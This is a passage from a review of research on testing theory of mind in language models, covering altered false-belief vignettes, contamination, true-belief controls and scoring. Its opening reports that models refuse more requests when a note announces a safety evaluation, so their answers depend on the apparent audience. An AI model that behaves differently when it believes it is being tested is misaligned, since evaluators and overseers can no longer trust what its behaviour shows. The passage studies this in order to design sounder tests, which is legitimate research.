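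The baseline note said only that the model was a helpful assistant. The table shows how much each of the other four notes raised the refusal rate, in percentage points, averaged over all models and languages.

| What the note added | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| The company logs responses to improve its service | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| An AI safety team reviews the logged responses | +7.1 | +1.8 |
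| A configuration tag marks a safety evaluation | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| This conversation is a formal, scored safety evaluation | +13.8 | +3.9 |

The most explicit note raised refusals of harmful requests for every model in every language, and the increase was statistically significant in 23 of the 24 combinations. The first two notes in the table provide the most useful comparison. Both say that someone keeps the model's responses, but only the second mentions a safety team, and neither uses the word "test". The refusal rate was 4.6 points higher with the second note than with the first, so monitoring alone doesn't explain the effect.

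These models learned about the test from the note rather than noticing it themselves. A note about a safety evaluation may also work as an instruction to be careful. The evidence on whether models recognize tests without such notes is mixed. Garg and colleagues cite work showing that frontier models can distinguish tests from ordinary use better than chance. But they also cite Sheshadri and colleagues, who found that only 5 of 25 models had a gap of more than 1 percent in how often they complied. Knecht and colleagues, whom they cite as well, found that models' written remarks about being in a test had limited effect on the models' behavior.

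A model could refuse more requests during a test while its estimate of the harm stays the same, just as people drive more carefully when they see a police car without changing their minds about the speed limit. But this shift in refusals is still a problem for tests that take a model's statements as sincere. If a model denies being conscious when a note announces a safety evaluation, and says it is unsure when there is no note, then at least one answer depends on the apparent audience, and the experimenter can't tell which one, if either, is sincere.

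A consistent answer would be better evidence, though not conclusive, because developers can train a model to give the same answer everywhere. An experimenter could also extend Smolin and Wilder's method by adding requests with and without signs of a test. If the inferred belief differed between the two, it would be hard to treat it as the model's stable view of the case.

### Controls for the conversation and the scoring

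The simplest control is to allow no follow-up questions and score only the first answer. If the follow-ups matter, researchers can write them in advance and have a program send them after every answer, right or wrong. Each item also needs a run in which the program just asks the question again, as in Huang and Zhang's experiment, to measure how often the answer changes without a challenge. Since models respond differently to different challenges, researchers should use several wordings.

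The results should include four counts: right answers kept, right answers lost, wrong answers corrected and wrong answers that stayed wrong. A single final score can't distinguish a model that recalculates from one that gives in. For questions without a known answer, such as whether a model is sentient, researchers can ask matched questions that assume opposite conclusions and publish the complete, unedited exchange.

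Scorers shouldn't know which model wrote an answer, which condition it came from, or whether it was a first or second attempt. They don't always need to know the right answer either. In a false-belief test, a scorer can record which container the model named, and a program can compare that with the answer key. This follows Beran's rule for scoring animal experiments.

It is hard to blind a grader completely. Garg and colleagues used a model as their grader and didn't tell it the note, the model being tested or the language. But it could recognize the language when responses were in Hindi or Tamil, and a response that mentioned the safety evaluation would have revealed the note. The grader's labels agreed strongly with those of a second model. A native speaker of each Indian language also reviewed a sample, but these reviewers could see the grader's label before giving their own, which may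 have made them more likely to agree. Agreement in Telugu was still only moderate.

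## What happens when the classic false-belief stories are altered?

A model can pass a false-belief test without any help from the experimenter if it has learned from its training text how such stories usually go. In the usual story, someone moves an object while its owner is away, and the owner looks in the old place. To test whether a model has learned more than this pattern, researchers use altered vignettes, classic stories with a small change that either reverses the right answer or should leave it the same. Much of this work began as a dispute over one paper in early 2023.

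### Kosinski's claim

Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave 40 false-belief stories to several language models. OpenAI's models did better with each release:

| Model | Release | Stories solved | Children at a similar level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci-001) | May 2020 | about 40% | 3.5 years old |
| GPT-3 (davinci-002) | January 2022 | 70% | 6 years old |
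| GPT-3.5 (davinci-003) | November 2022 | 90% | 7 years old |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 95% | not given |

An earlier version of Kosinski's paper gave GPT-3.5 a score of 93 percent and compared it to nine-year-olds. Natalie Shapira and colleagues ran his code for *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* and got 85 or 87.5 percent, depending on how they counted one borderline answer. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) still repeats the 93 percent score and the comparison to nine-year-olds, although Kosinski had already cut the score drastically.

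In one of the stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Kosinski had GPT-3.5 complete sentences about her. After "She believes that the bag is full of", the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 99 percent. After a sentence about her delight at finding the bag, followed by "She loves eating", it gave "chocolate" 82 percent. When the sentence was about what Sam sees when she opens the bag, it gave "popcorn" 100 percent, so it could still identify the contents correctly.

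These stories had no true-belief controls, so the character was wrong in every one. A model that always named the label would have answered the belief questions about containers correctly, even if it ignored what the character had seen.

### Ullman's alterations

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) altered two of the 40 stories in four ways each and measured GPT-3.5's probabilities for the same kinds of sentence. In the altered popcorn stories, Sam either knows that the bag contains popcorn or has no reason to think it contains chocolate. The table shows the probability of "chocolate".

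| Change to the popcorn story | "She believes that the bag is full of" | "She loves eating" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 82% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend she believes has told her to ignore the label | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |

The changes hardly affected the first completion. Ullman noticed that the model was especially likely to follow the label when Sam read it at the end of the story, which suggests that sentence order mattered more than what Sam knew.

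The version in which Sam can't read is weaker evidence than the others. She can't see into the bag either, so she can't know what it contains. "Popcorn" would be as unjustified as "chocolate", and the best completion would be something else.

The transparent bag produced the only completion in which "popcorn" was more likely, at 58 percent to 36. Ullman had first reported that the model got this one wrong too, but he later found that his prompt had two spaces instead of one before "Sam finds the bag". The extra space made "chocolate" more likely, at 53 percent. A failure on an altered story can therefore be an accident of formatting, just as a pass can.

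In the other story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves for school. Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves for work, and then John comes back. The table shows how likely GPT-3.5 was to name the place where John had left the cat, an answer that is wrong in every altered version.

| Change to the cat story | "thinks that the cat is" | "will look for the cat" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 98% |
| The containers are a glass chest and a transparent plastic box | 94% | 90% |
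| The cat is *on* the basket and then *on* the box, and John looks around | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat, and John believes him | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

The errors with transparent containers persisted when Ullman added that John looked carefully around the room. The model also failed when the containers were opaque but the cat's tail stuck out of the box.

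In all four altered versions, the model did worse with "thinks" than with "will look for". Trott and colleagues measured the same effect in other models. In the question about Mark, the wrong answer got 99 percent with "thinks" and 54 percent with "will look for".

Some of the cat stories are also slightly contradictory. The original ends with the statement that John "doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away", and Ullman kept this sentence. It is hard to reconcile with a phone call in which Mark announced the move. In the last version the sentence refers to both men, although Mark moved the cat himself. These contradictions may explain some of the errors, but not those in the popcorn stories, which have no such sentence.

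### How often the models failed

Eight examples are too few to show how often a model fails, so Shapira and colleagues applied Ullman's changes to every story in Kosinski's collection where they fit. They also added true-belief controls to the stories about containers, such as a bottle of beer labeled "beer". The resulting set had 183 questions.

This was one of six tests in a larger study of 15 models. For the other five, the researchers calculated the score a program would get by always giving the most common answer. GPT-4 here refers to the March 2023 version.

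| Test | Most common answer | Best model | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of shapes that behave like people | 52% | 96% | 94% |
| Social IQa, on motives and reactions | 36% | 79% | 79% |
| ToMi, on moved objects | 56% | 70% | 70% |
| What follows from "knows" and "thinks" | 63% | 63% | 43% |
| Faux pas stories, all four questions right | 30% | 27% | 27% |

Three models from the company AI21 scored exactly 63 percent on the fourth test, which matches the baseline of giving the same answer to every question. Without that baseline, their score might look like a modest ability. GPT-4 scored below the baseline on this test but far above it on the first two.

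Only four of the 15 models, all from OpenAI, took the test with the altered stories. GPT-4 answered 75 percent of its questions correctly, fewer than davinci-003 (79 percent) and about as many as davinci-002 (76 percent). The averages hide a large change in which questions the models got right. For stories about moved objects, Shapira and colleagues give these figures for the questions about beliefs:

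| Type of story | davinci-002 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original false-belief story | not given | 97.5% |
| Someone tells the character about the move | not given | 83.3% |
| The question is about the person who moved the object | 93.8% | 68.8% |
| "In" becomes "on" | 71.4% | 0% |
| The containers are transparent | 66.7% | 0% |

GPT-4 was nearly perfect on the original stories and always wrong on two kinds of altered story. A model guessing between the two containers would be right about half the time, so a score of zero suggests GPT-4 was consistently applying the usual pattern. The older model's scores of around 70 percent aren't necessarily a sign of more understanding, since they aren't far above chance.

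The zeros warrant caution for two reasons. Each type had at most 20 stories, one for each original. The questions were multiple-choice, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes replied "both" or "none of the above", so a wrong answer didn't always mean the model had chosen the wrong container. However, the researchers got similar results when they reran the questions.

In the stories about mislabeled containers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than earlier models when the character couldn't read the label or had written it. The paper is inconsistent about transparent containers, describing the newer models as better in one place and worse in another.

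Most of the models did well on the true-belief controls. But Shapira and colleagues point out that the right answer was usually also the last content the story mentioned, so a model could have succeeded by naming whatever came last.

A model can fail a true-belief story by giving the answer that fits the false-belief version. In one example, Natalie puts a ring in box A, and Michal moves it to box B. When Natalie was out of the room during the move, ChatGPT correctly answered that she would look in box A. When Natalie had never left the room, it gave the same answer and said she hadn't seen Michal move the ring. Nothing in the second story supports this explanation, which would have been correct for the first.

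### Kosinski's stricter test

Kosinski revised his paper over the following year and gave it a more cautious title. The version from February 2024, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, still uses 40 tasks, but each task now consists of eight stories. For the popcorn bag, the first four are:

1. Sam reads the label without looking inside, as before.
2. Sam opens the bag and looks inside, then reads the label.
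3. The label correctly says "popcorn".
4. Sam reads the label, then a cousin phones to say that the bag contains popcorn. Sam believes her cousin.

The other four stories swap popcorn and chocolate. After each story, the model completes one sentence about what is in the bag and another about what Sam tells a friend she has found. It gets credit for the task only if all 16 answers are right. In the controls for the cat story, John watches Mark move the cat, Mark tells him about it afterwards, or Mark takes the cat out of the basket and puts it back.

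The revision removed some possible cues. The cat story no longer includes the statement that John doesn't know what happened, which nearly gave away the answer. The sentence about Sam's belief no longer contains the word "believes".

These controls defeat the simplest rules, as the popcorn bag shows:

| Version | Right answer about Sam's belief | Always name the label | Always name the contents |
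|---|---|---|---|
| Sam reads the label only | chocolate | right | wrong |
| Sam looks inside | popcorn | wrong | right |
| The label is correct | popcorn | right | right |
| Her cousin tells her | popcorn | wrong | right |

The pattern is the same when popcorn and chocolate are swapped. A model that always names the contents therefore gets six of the eight belief questions right, or 75 percent, but solves no tasks. If the test had averaged the answers, this model would have looked fairly good at theory of mind, even though its answers don't depend on Sam.

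Guessing doesn't work either. If a model always knows what the bag contains but guesses between two answers about what Sam believes, its chance of solving a task is:

(1/2)⁸ = 1/256

Across 40 tasks, it would solve 0.16 on average. If it also guessed about the contents, its chance of solving a task would fall to (1/2)¹⁶, or 1 in 65,536.

The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 30 of the 40 tasks, or 75 percent, which guessing can't explain. It solved 90 percent of the tasks about containers and 60 percent of those about moved objects. GPT-3.5 solved 20 percent, and the smaller and older models solved almost none.

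A model could pass all eight versions of the popcorn story by following a more complicated rule, such as naming the label unless the story mentions that Sam looked inside or that somebody told her the truth. But following this rule comes close to keeping track of what Sam has found out, and it's not obvious what separates the two. Povinelli and Vonk raised the same difficulty about chimpanzees.

Kosinski also gave GPT-4 the story one sentence at a time. After the first sentence, which says that the bag contains popcorn, GPT-4 predicted that Sam would tell her friend about popcorn. "Chocolate" became more likely once the story mentioned the label, and almost certain once it said that Sam didn't look inside. So the model's answer depended on more than the false label.

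GPT-3.5's score fell from 90 to 60 percent when Kosinski revised the stories, and from 60 to 20 percent when he added the true-belief controls. Kosinski treats the second drop as a sign that the controls exposed a weakness in the older model. But the controls also added questions, which gave the model more chances to fail. Suppose the 60 percent score required four right answers per task, covering the false-belief story and its reverse, and the model made its errors independently. With 16 questions of the same difficulty, its score would fall to 0.6⁴, or about 13 percent, which is lower than the actual 20 percent. The calculation is rough because real errors probably cluster in particular stories, but the second drop alone doesn't show that true-belief stories were harder for GPT-3.5 than false-belief ones.

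The comparison with six-year-olds is also uneven. Kosinski took the children's scores from a review of 178 earlier studies, and he notes that such studies usually score children less strictly than he scored the model. Children would presumably solve fewer tasks if they had to answer all 16 questions per task correctly, so the comparison, if anything, understates how well the model did relative to them.

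GPT-4 passed many of these controls but got every question about transparent containers wrong in Shapira's version. These results are compatible because Kosinski's controls don't include transparent containers or a cat that sits *on* a box. They state outright that Sam looks inside or that John is in the room, whereas Ullman's stories require the model to infer from the word "glass" what John can see.

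The order of events also differs between the two stories. In Kosinski's, a cousin phones after Sam has read the label, so the truth comes last. In Ullman's, a friend warned Sam beforehand, so the label comes last. A model that gives too much weight to the end of a story would pass the first version and fail the second. This can't fully explain GPT-4's results, though, because GPT-4 completed Sam's phone call with "popcorn" 88.5 percent of the time even when she looked inside the bag and then read the false label.

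Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) ask for a wider range of controls, including some for associative learning, in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter about Kosinski's paper. They recommend building a case gradually from several kinds of evidence, as researchers who study animals and children do.

### Stories the model may have seen before

Contamination means that a test item, or a close copy of it, appears in a model's training text. If that text includes both a test story and its answer, the model may reproduce the answer without working it out.

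Shapira and colleagues compare a story about a bottle of beer labeled "wine" with one about a hard drive of audio files labeled "video files". The two match almost sentence by sentence. In each, a container holds one thing but is labeled as holding another, and someone who has never seen it before reads the label. A model that had memorized the first story could complete the second by substituting the words.

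Researchers need new test items, but changing the names and objects rules out only exact memorization. An altered vignette also tests whether a model has memorized the pattern, because the familiar ending is now wrong. Having the classic stories in its training data could even lower a model's score on altered ones. GPT-4 scored 97.5 percent on the originals and zero on two of the alterations, a gap we would expect from such contamination, though it could have other causes.

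A research assistant who was blind to the hypothesis wrote Kosinski's original false-belief stories in August 2021. The models' training text came from before September 2021, so the stories were new to the models. The true-belief controls came in 2023, after the debate had started, and Kosinski doesn't claim that whoever wrote them was blind to the hypothesis.

He also argues that some exposure to similar stories is unavoidable and even central to his claim. He thinks models may acquire theory of mind from reading about people with mistaken beliefs, much as children acquire it partly from stories and conversation. In his view, a model would still need something like theory of mind to adapt a memorized ending to the controls and reversed stories.

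Contamination is a bigger worry for tests that reuse published items. Strachan and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, compared models with 1,907 people and found that GPT-4 performed at or above human level on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report the criticism that GPT-4's training text probably included many of the tasks. They contrast those tasks with questions that Z. Chen and colleagues wrote from scratch, on which GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people.

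Outsiders usually can't check for contamination directly, because companies don't publish the training text. Shapira and colleagues checked indirectly, using a second set of Social IQa questions that the benchmark's creators had kept secret. A model that had memorized the public questions should have done better on them than on the secret ones, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did about equally well on both. This is some evidence against exact memorization, though the researchers call it inconclusive, and a model could still have learned from similar questions elsewhere.

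Including a test in a model's training text doesn't guarantee a good score on it. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training text had included test data from a large collection called BIG-bench. GPT-4 did worse than the simple baseline on the questions about "knows" and "thinks", which come from that collection, though its training text may not have included those particular questions.

Publishing a test can also make it less useful for evaluating later models. Kosinski published his stories, so a later model may have trained on them. If so, its score wouldn't be comparable to GPT-4's. Ullman chose not to provide a program for generating more alterations because he feared that developers could train models on its output without revealing what the models had learned. He apologized in a footnote because his own paper would probably cause this problem for future researchers.

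### New alterations for reasoning models

For this reason, de Haan and colleagues wrote new stories in 2025 or early 2026 that were based on Ullman's changes, instead of reusing his stories. They replaced his popcorn bag with a shoe box labeled "nike shoes" that holds children's toys, and his cat with a flower. They tested Claude with its reasoning mode on and off, GPT-5, Grok 3 mini and DeepSeek R1. They had eight stories but report scores for only seven, with two questions each.

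The table shows the points each model earned on each story. Each question is worth one point, and an answer earned half a point if it came close or if the model corrected it when asked why.

| Altered story | Claude, reasoning on | Claude, reasoning off | GPT-5 | Grok 3 mini | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shoe box is see-through | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Jake cannot read a road sign | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
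| A friend tells Jake to ignore the label | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Jake wrote the label himself | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Lin moves the flower between transparent containers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The flower is *on* the containers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lin phones Adu about the move | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total out of 14 | 10 | 7 | 9.5 | 9 | 9 |

With its reasoning mode on, Claude got full marks on five of the seven stories and zero on the other two. The other models also did well on those five and failed almost completely on the other two.

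Some of the smaller drops in accuracy come from how the questions are worded. In one case, DeepSeek R1 had to judge whether it was true that Jake, a shoe enthusiast, was delighted to find the box. In its reasoning, it first concluded that he shouldn't be, because he believed his friend about the toys. It then treated the statement it was judging as part of the story, and answered that he was delighted.

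The models handled a see-through shoe box much better than transparent containers for the flower. The difference may lie in the wording. The shoe-box story adds that "you can see what is inside", while the flower story mentions only a transparent bag and an aquarium, so the model must work out what Adu will notice when he walks in. The models had only this description to go on, whereas the apes in the barrier experiments had looked through the cloth themselves. Keller and Eisenmann describe an experiment by Pi and colleagues that fits the explanation based on wording. Models corrected many of their errors on Ullman's stories when the researchers spelled out what a transparent container implies.

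Claude's reasoning summary for the story with "on" shows where the answer went wrong. Adu puts the flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. The summary lists these events correctly, including the word "on". It then notes that Adu doesn't know about the move, calls the story a "classic false belief task" and concludes that he will look on the chest. It never mentions that a flower on top of a suitcase is in plain view. This is what we would expect if Claude had answered wrongly because it recognized the test, though written reasoning can be unreliable.

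De Haan and colleagues argue, however, that these two changes aren't trivial, because a reader has to picture the room to see why they matter.

The flower stories are also open to another reading. In Ullman's story with "on", John looked around the room, but the new version leaves this out and still says that Adu doesn't know what happened. Someone could reasonably answer that Adu will head for the chest before he notices the suitcase. De Haan and colleagues don't report how people answered, so it's hard to say how wrong the models were.

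The totals come from only 14 questions, and the most striking failures come from two stories. The three-point advantage of Claude's reasoning mode could easily be due to the wording of a few questions. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show what later models can do.

### Matched true beliefs in a larger test

Larger numbers are available for ordinary true-belief controls. De Haan and colleagues reproduce scores that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025 for a reworded version of ToMi. The "o" models other than GPT-4o are OpenAI's early reasoning models, and the effort setting controls how much they reason before answering.

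| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77% | 59.5% | 68.3% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% | 68% |
| o1, high effort | 97% | 49% | 73% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64% |

o1-preview scores 100 percent on the false-belief questions, where GPT-4o does poorly, but only 36 percent on the true-belief ones. A model that always assumed the character was mistaken would score 100 percent on the first set and close to zero on the second. o1-preview's results are closer to that pattern than to those of a model that tracks who saw what.

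Raising reasoning effort from low to high affected different models differently. On true-belief questions, o1 improved from 37 to 49 percent, and it stayed nearly perfect on false-belief questions. The other model, o3-mini, gained 37 points on false-belief questions but lost 37 on true-belief questions, leaving its average unchanged.

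## What does passing or failing an altered story show?

In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn she has never seen before and reads the label. The responder must say whether she thinks the bag contains popcorn or chocolate. The table shows how three imaginary responders would do on three versions of this story. One keeps track of what Sam can see, one repeats the label, and one always names the food that isn't in the bag.

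| Story | Tracks what Sam can see | Repeats the label | Names what isn't in the bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque bag labeled "chocolate" | chocolate (right) | chocolate (right) | chocolate (right) |
| Opaque bag labeled "popcorn" | popcorn (right) | popcorn (right) | chocolate (wrong) |
| Transparent bag labeled "chocolate" | popcorn (right) | chocolate (wrong) | chocolate (wrong) |
| Score | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

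All three pass the classic story in the first row, so a pass there doesn't distinguish between them. Passing one of the other stories excludes only particular rules. Both shortcuts fail the transparent-bag story, but the correctly labeled bag is still needed, because a responder that names the missing food unless the bag is transparent would get the first and third stories right and fail only with the correctly labeled bag.

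A responder that repeats the label unless the story contains the word "transparent" would get all three right. To test for this, an experimenter could add a story in which Sam is blindfolded and a friend reads her the label on a transparent bag, so that "chocolate" is the right answer again. Passing an altered story is evidence only against the shortcuts that would have failed it. As with the behavior rules proposed for chimpanzees, a critic can always think of another shortcut, though a rule with many exceptions is a less believable account of what a model has learned.

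*Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) mentions a warning from theory-of-mind researchers that a subject could, like the third responder, solve false-belief tasks just by presuming that the protagonist will make mistakes. One model seems to have done something similar in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, where Strachan and colleagues used stories about faux pas. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa comes round and calls them horrible. The key question is whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, and in the standard test the right answer to this kind of question is always no.

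Llama 2 beat the human participants on this test, with a perfect score in all but one of its 15 runs, although it was the weakest model on most of the other tests. Strachan and colleagues then varied how likely it was that the speaker knew. According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), the model failed to adjust when a story implied that the speaker did know, so it had apparently been attributing ignorance to everyone.

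### Why one failure might outweigh many passes

Ullman argues that failures on altered stories should count for more than a model's average score. Suppose a machine correctly answers 100 questions like 5 × 5 and 3 × 7, then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average is about 99 percent, but the one failure is better evidence than the 100 successes of whether it has learned to multiply or has memorized a table, because a memorized table would produce the same successes.

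We can put this in terms of odds:

odds after a result = odds before × P(result | model tracks beliefs) / P(result | model follows the usual pattern)

A model that tracks beliefs and a model that follows the usual pattern are about equally likely to pass the classic stories, so even 20 passes hardly change the odds of belief tracking. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the pattern-following model always fails the transparent-bag story and the belief tracker fails it 10 percent of the time. A single failure then divides the odds of belief tracking by 10. If the belief tracker would fail half the time, the same failure only halves the odds. Ullman's argument therefore depends on the altered story being easy for anyone with theory of mind.

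The kind of error also matters. Someone who multiplies 213 by 261 and gets 55,493 instead of 55,593 has probably slipped while carrying, and we would still say they can multiply. Someone who has only memorized a small multiplication table is unlikely to get that close. A story with two containers allows only one wrong answer, so a single mistake can't show whether the model slipped or never had the ability. Researchers need the pattern of errors across many alterations to tell the difference.

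Ullman also wants researchers to start from a strong presumption that models lack theory of mind, because people readily see minds where there are none, such as in the wind. This bias is a good reason to distrust the impression a model makes in conversation, but it seems a weaker reason to discount a test score, since comparing answers with a key leaves less room for it.

### Crediting the machine or discarding the test

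Kosinski argued that if models pass the standard tests, we must either credit them with theory of mind or doubt that the tests measure it in people. Ullman answered that models didn't really pass, but he expected that later ones might pass both the classic stories and the altered ones. He thinks that even then we could decline to credit the models with theory of mind and still accept that the tests measure it in people.

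His reason is that people judge minds by what probably produced the behavior as well as by the behavior itself. You can ignore a recording of "Have a nice day" triggered by a simple detector, but it would be rude to ignore a person who said it. Children hear far less language than a model is trained on, and they are probably structured differently. A child who passes the Sally–Anne task probably didn't do so by absorbing thousands of similar stories, so the test can be informative about children but much less so about models.

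This seems right, but it leaves open what would persuade a skeptic. If no set of passed tests is enough, the evidence has to come from how the model works or how its developers trained it. Ullman believes that any human mental ability, including theory of mind, could in principle be reproduced in silicon, and he suggests combining language models with existing computational models of how people reason about minds. The designers of such a system would at least know how the computational models in it were meant to reach their answers.

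A later model may also pass because the company trained it on the examples an earlier version failed, a problem Hu and colleagues call "training away". They compare this to a multiplication program that stores every question it gets wrong, together with the right answer. Its score rises, but it is still only looking up answers. Writing new stories doesn't fully solve the problem, because the company may also train on stories that researchers send to its servers. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend testing openly available models that nobody is updating.

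### Finding the missing inference

A model could also fail an altered story because it misses an inference other than the one being tested. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) looked for the missing inference in stories with transparent containers. In a typical story, Anna finds a see-through container of ice cream with a "jam" label. She reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to say which of the two she loves eating.

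The researchers changed a few words at a time to state something a reader would normally infer. They ran 14 scenarios 20 times each on 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table shows how often the models answered with the true contents.

| What the story says | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
| It is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| It is transparent and "anyone can see inside of" it | 19% | 20% |
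| Anna looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She reads the label, looks, and recognizes what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She reads the label, looks, and recognizes what *it says* | not tested | 27% |
| She reads the label, looks, and visualizes what is inside | not tested | 56% |

Guessing between the two foods would give a score of 50 percent, so the models' 20 percent shows a strong bias toward the label. Explaining that the container was see-through made no difference. Saying that Anna looked at it helped a bit, and saying that she recognized the contents raised GPT-4's score to 90 percent.

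The last two rows are controls for two other ways the extra sentence could have improved the results. Both factors helped, but neither explains most of the improvement. First, the extra sentence puts more words between the label and the answer, which might have weakened the label's influence. A sentence with the same structure about recognizing what the label said gave only 27 percent. Second, the extra sentence mentions Anna's state of mind, which might have made the model more likely to take her into account. "Visualizes" also refers to her state of mind, and it gave 56 percent.

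Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 attributed Anna's delight to the last thing the story said she noticed. In the most successful version, she recognizes the contents just before she is delighted. This can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4 also improved when she looked first and read the label last. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that the sentence may have worked for reasons they didn't test.

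The paper concludes that GPT-4 does more than match patterns, but that its ability is less robust than human theory of mind. Its first reason is that the new stories are no more similar to the classic ones than the old altered stories were, so familiarity doesn't explain the higher scores. This rules out a model that always repeats the label, but not one that names whatever the story says the character recognizes, which requires no understanding of how seeing affects belief.

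It's also unclear whether the missing inference is separate from theory of mind. If GPT-4 didn't know what "transparent" meant, that would be a gap in its vocabulary or its knowledge of physics. The experiment didn't support that explanation, though it doesn't prove that GPT-4 understands the word. The step that helped most was the one from looking at something to knowing what it is. Whether chimpanzees understand that step was a central question in the dispute between Povinelli and his critics, and Pi and colleagues themselves call it arguably a crucial part of theory of mind. So their experiment explains GPT-4's failure, but it may still be a failure of theory of mind.

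Strachan and colleagues found a more excusable failure. GPT-4 did badly on the faux pas stories, and in nearly all its errors it said that the story didn't give enough information. The model might have been unable to work out that Lisa didn't know about the curtains, unable to choose between several explanations, or too cautious to commit to one. When the researchers asked instead whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every question right, which fits excessive caution best. But the correct answer in the original stories was always "didn't know", so the improvement is convincing only alongside the results from stories in which the speaker probably did know.

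### Misleading stories and explanations nobody has tested

An altered story can contain words that lead a careful reader towards the wrong answer. Hu and colleagues give an example from the set that Shapira and colleagues compiled. A hard drive contains audio files, "yet, confusingly", its label says "video files". A new engineer finds it, and her boss tells her that it contains audio and that she should ignore the label. The right answer is that she believes her boss, but "yet" and "confusingly" may make a reader expect her to be confused.

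The problem arises partly because researchers turned a scene into text. A child watching dolls act out a story chooses what to focus on, and most of what is visible doesn't matter. A reader, however, assumes the writer mentioned each detail for a reason. Suppose a story about a transparent bag adds that Sam can't smell or taste what is inside. In a live scene this would be too obvious to notice, but in writing it may suggest that Sam has to rely on the label. Shapira and colleagues speculated that models give the false label too much weight for a similar reason, because they are trained to be cooperative. Researchers could test this by deleting the suggestive words and leaving the rest of the story unchanged.

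The sentence saying that Adu doesn't know what happened may also have misled the models in the two flower stories by de Haan and colleagues that nearly all of them failed. But four of the five models got full marks on the version where Lin phones Adu about the move, which contains the same sentence, so the sentence isn't enough by itself to cause a wrong answer.

The misleading sentence could still matter more in the two difficult stories. The phone-call version includes a statement that Adu believes what Lin told him, which a model can weigh against the misleading sentence. The other two include no statement that Adu notices the flower. De Haan and colleagues could have separated these explanations by running each story without the misleading sentence and, separately, with a statement that Adu sees the flower.

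They support their own explanation, that a reader has to picture the room, with a similar mistake from another test. A boy who is cleaning the kitchen drops a bag of flour, which goes everywhere, and his father comes in and says how clean everything is. Claude and Grok 3 mini considered sarcasm but decided that the father had looked only at the part that was already clean. Anyone picturing the kitchen would expect him to have noticed the mess.

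The idea is plausible, but de Haan and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis and don't test it. Keller and Eisenmann make a related suggestion, that models learn about the world only through language and have never seen a transparent bag. This doesn't obviously apply to models that also train on images. And people blind from birth can learn from conversation that others see through glass, so sight can't be necessary for learning this.

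A simple first test would be to ask the model, in a separate run, whether Adu would see the flower as he walked in. If it answers yes but still predicts that he will look on the chest, it can make the inference but didn't use it for the prediction. If it answers no, the problem is in its understanding of the scene.

### People fail some of these stories too

Ullman called his alterations trivial and assumed that people would handle them easily. Strachan and colleagues gave such altered stories to 757 people and found that they, too, failed on half of the alterations. Pi and colleagues report that the transparent container was one of the alterations people found difficult. Almost everyone had passed the ordinary false-belief stories.

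Many people fail some altered stories even though they have theory of mind, so failing one can't by itself show that someone lacks it. In the earlier calculation, failing such a story changes the odds much less than Ullman assumed. Strachan and colleagues couldn't tell whether participants who failed had stuck to the familiar script or overlooked what transparency implies, and the same uncertainty applies to the models.

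Still, Hu and colleagues note that models scored significantly worse than people on these stories. A fair comparison would give both the same altered stories and report the difference for each one, instead of assuming that people would score 100 percent. It would also help to know whether people correct themselves when asked to reread the story, because errors from carelessness should mostly disappear on a second reading, while errors from a missing ability should not.

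### Matching people's answers or matching how they reach them

Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement about models comes from two meanings of "having theory of mind". Suppose people observe somebody's actions, *A*, and arrive at a conclusion about that person's mental state, *M*. The process that takes them from one to the other is *f*. A model that gets the same information arrives at *M′* by its own process, *f′*:

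people: M = f(A)

model: M′ = f′(A)

A model that gives the same answers as people may not reach them in the same way. A multiplication table and a multiplication procedure, for example, can give the same answers to small problems.

Some researchers make a still stronger claim about *f*. They think people have an internal theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, and that they run it backwards to infer the mental state. In its mathematical form:

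P(mental state | action) ∝ P(action | mental state) × P(mental state)

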